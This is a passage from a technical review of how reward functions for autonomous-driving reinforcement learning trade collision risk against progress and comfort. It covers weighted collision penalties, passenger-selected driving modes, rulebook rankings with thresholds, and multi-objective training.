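| Hitting a vehicle at v m/s | −C × (1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Crossing a red stop line | −C | 0 to 1 |
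| Accelerating or turning too hard, per step | −C | 0 to 0.01 |

In a collision at 10 m/s, a car with the highest weight loses 2 points, as much as it earns from eight waypoints. A car with a weight of 0.1 loses 0.2 points, less than it earns from one waypoint, and it can keep driving because a collision ends the drive only when the weight is at least 0.5. The researchers wanted some reckless drivers in the simulation so that the policy would learn to cope with them.

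The weights affected how the cars drove. In 49% of collisions, one of the cars had a collision weight below 0.1, although fewer than a fifth of randomly chosen pairs would include such a car. But increasing the weight on the penalty for hitting the edge of the road beyond 0.25 made no further difference.

Sisask and colleagues set the penalty weights to their maximum for their tests, but their better policy still often ran red lights. They examined 110 violations and estimated that 84% occurred because their rule for when a car has entered a junction differed from CARLA's. In the other 16%, the car swerved into the oncoming lane to avoid the stop line, which covered only its own lane. A higher weight would only have increased the incentive to swerve. The researchers suggest also penalising a car for driving through the junction while the light is red.

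The reward had no term for giving way. In 63 staged encounters at junctions, the car on the main road yielded to the car on the side road 59% of the time. They avoided collisions only because both cars ran the same policy and could coordinate who went first. Human drivers expect the car on the side road to wait. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

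Gigaflow's own policy scored 93 on a set of CARLA routes where the Tartu policies scored about 30, and it drove more than 3 million simulated km between incidents in traffic made up of its own copies. The Tartu policies had networks a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had never trained on CARLA's maps, so their failures don't show that the method is unsound. But Gigaflow trained only on synthetic maps, as *TerraZero* (2026) notes, and its policy receives exact information about nearby traffic that, according to *Pictura* (2026), hardly any car's sensors could supply.

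Jaeger and colleagues object that learning many driving styles may take more data than learning one, and that someone still has to tune the weights at the end. Gigaflow used about a trillion samples, while a larger version of CaRL used a billion and scored almost the same on nuPlan with reacting traffic, 93.1 against Gigaflow's 93.8. The sample counts somewhat overstate CaRL's advantage, because Gigaflow's samples are counted separately for every car in the simulation. Gigaflow's simulator is also much faster, and the two systems used a similar amount of computing in total.

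### Letting the passenger choose

In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) let the passenger pick the reward by voice. A language model sorts each request into "fast", "comfort" or "stop" and asks the passenger to confirm it. The system then switches between two policies, one trained for fast driving and one for comfort. Both also learned to obey the stop command.

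| Term, per one-second step | Fast | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Speed as a share of the limit | × 3 | × 1.5 |
| Following at a typical human distance | × 3 | × 1.5 |
| Jerk | No penalty | −jerk² |
| Stopping for a red light or pedestrian | +2 | +2 |
| Breaking a traffic rule | −10 | −10 |
| Collision | −50 | −50 |

The collision penalty is 50 points in both modes. A car in fast mode makes up for it with about 17 seconds of driving at the speed limit, while a car in comfort mode needs 33. A passenger who asks for a faster ride therefore halves the weight of a collision relative to speed, even when the collision is with somebody outside the car.

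In the SUMO traffic simulator, on a single-lane road with traffic lights and pedestrians, the fast policy averaged 4.5 m/s and the comfort policy 4.4 m/s. The average time gap to the car ahead differed more, at 3.0 seconds for the fast policy and 6.4 seconds for the comfort policy. Neither policy had a collision in 25 test drives, but a policy that crashed on one drive in nine on average would still have about a 5% chance of completing 25 drives without a crash.

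The comfort reward has the same flaw as Roach's. On an empty road, a car trained with it gets at most 1.5 a second for driving but 2 a second for waiting at a red light. It would lose 10 for stopping unnecessarily at a green light, but it could gain by slowing down to catch the next red. The small difference in average speed suggests that it rarely did so.

The stop command rewards standing still and penalises anything except braking, whether the car is at a safe kerb or on a pedestrian crossing. Its formula has no collision term. The language model classified 32 of 33 sample requests correctly and misclassified a request to stop as a request for comfort. The confirmation question should catch such errors, but it also delays any emergency stop a passenger requests.

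### Ranking the objectives

All of these designs let a large enough gain in progress outweigh some risk of a collision, which ranking collision avoidance above progress would prevent. Censi and colleagues proposed a flexible form of ranking in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly a manoeuvre breaks it, and some rules rank above others. One manoeuvre is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. Designers can leave two rules unranked relative to each other, in which case the rulebook may not determine which of two manoeuvres is better.

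Suppose a delivery van blocks a two-way street, and the car behind can wait or cross the centre line to pass. A weighted sum might use this cost, where lower is better:

cost = crash probability in millionths + 2 × seconds over the line + seconds of delay

| Manoeuvre | Crash probability | Over the line | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the van to leave | 0.1 in a million | 0 s | 90 s | 90.1 |
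| Slow down, look, then pass | 1 in a million | 4 s | 10 s | 19 |
| Pass at once | 10 in a million | 3 s | 2 s | 18 |

With the weighted sum, the car passes immediately, which saves eight seconds of delay and one second over the line compared with the careful pass but carries ten times the crash risk. With a ranking that puts collisions first, the car waits, because waiting has the lowest crash probability. Delay doesn't affect that decision, so the car waits forever if the van has broken down.

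The same ranking would have kept the car from setting out. A parked car is less likely to cause a crash than a moving one, so any trip, however short or urgent, ranks below staying parked.

A threshold can get the car moving. If the ranking treats every crash probability below 2 in a million as equally acceptable, waiting and passing carefully tie on safety, while passing at once exceeds the limit and is ruled out. The car then slows down, looks and passes if the next rule is to minimise delay, but stays behind the van if the next rule is to avoid crossing the centre line. Designers therefore have to check the order of the lower-ranked rules too.

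Thresholds create abrupt changes. If the limit is a risk of 2 in a million, a manoeuvre with a risk of 2.1 in a million is unacceptable however much time it saves, while one with a risk of 1.9 is preferred to one with a risk of 0.1 if it saves a tenth of a second. A weighted sum would treat risks of 1.9 and 2.1 almost alike.

In *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Li and Czarnecki trained a driving agent using thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, which forecasts a separate return for each objective and each possible action. The agent discards actions whose forecast for the top objective falls below a threshold, then repeats this for the next objective with the remaining actions. If no action reaches the threshold, it takes the best available. In the SUMO simulator, the agent learned to change lanes and give way at junctions, and it could also drive on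 a ring road it had not seen in training. However, the agent's safety depends on its forecasts, because an action whose risk is underestimated passes the first threshold and may then be chosen for its speed.

A ranking of pass-or-fail rules can also be written as a weighted sum. With three rules, penalties of 4, 2 and 1 are enough, because the penalty for breaking both lesser rules is 3, which is less than the 4 for breaking the top one. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to turn a ranking into one smooth score. Its planner could produce 7 to 10 plans a second in simulation. The method fails for a quantity with no upper limit, such as the time spent waiting behind a blocked lane.

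### Keeping objectives apart during training

In *Deconstructing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, Ajridi, Röpke and colleagues split the single reward of DeepDrive Zero, a small driving simulator, into the parts its designers had added together. Depending on the task, these are distance to the destination, arrival, g-force, jerk, collisions and leaving the lane. Their training method forecasts each part separately and combines the forecasts only when the agent compares actions, using a formula that represents the passenger's preferences.

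If that formula is a weighted sum, separating the parts should make no difference to the driving, and in the tests it made almost none. Separating them does let engineers see which part a policy is sacrificing. The method matters more when the passenger's preferences can't be expressed as a sum of rewards for each step. For example, a passenger might tolerate two hard stops but feel sick after a third. Whether the car should brake hard then depends on how many times it has already done so, and the reward for a single step doesn't include that count. Ajridi and colleagues therefore give the agent a running total for each objective.

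They tested this with a more complicated formula on a road with a parked bicycle. An ordinary agent, which applied the formula at every step, learned to drive away from both the bicycle and its destination. It lost 10 points for a step without progress but only 0.5 for a step that took it one unit further away, and approaching the destination brought heavier penalties for g-force. The agent that used running totals learned steadily. But total progress is hardly ever exactly zero, so this agent would rarely have received the 10-point penalty. The two agents were effectively pursuing different objectives, so the comparison is less informative than it looks.

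When two cars had to cross a junction, neither method learned to drive. In the simplest task, with one car on an empty road, the researchers also trained a network that offers several policies along the Pareto front instead of one. Choosing between complete driving styles is easier than guessing at weights for the objectives. Users still need to check how each policy behaves, since the one that maximised smoothness barely moved.

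### Decisions left to people

The designs differ in when people make the trade-off and who makes it.

| Design | Decided before training | Decided afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Route completion | Which infractions end a drive, the size of each factor, the discount factor | Nothing |
| Many weightings | The terms and the range of each weight | An engineer sets the weights |
| Passenger requests | The reward for each mode | The passenger picks a mode |
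| Ranking | For a trained agent, the rules, their order and any thresholds | For a planner that applies the ranking while driving, the order can still change |
| Separate objectives | The list of objectives, and sometimes the formula that combines them | Someone may choose from a set of policies |

In every design, someone has to choose the reward terms, and weights, rankings or passenger requests can't make up for a missing term. The Tartu cars had no term for giving way, so no setting would have taught them that cars on the side road should wait.

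In each design, people also set the acceptable risk of a crash, but it is easier to find in some designs than in others. With a ranking and a threshold, designers can write it as a number, such as 2 in a million, which a regulator could question. In CaRL, it has to be calculated from the discount factor, the penalty T and the speed of the car. In the passenger-directed car, it changes when the passenger asks to go faster, and the pedestrians who share that risk cannot tell that it has changed.
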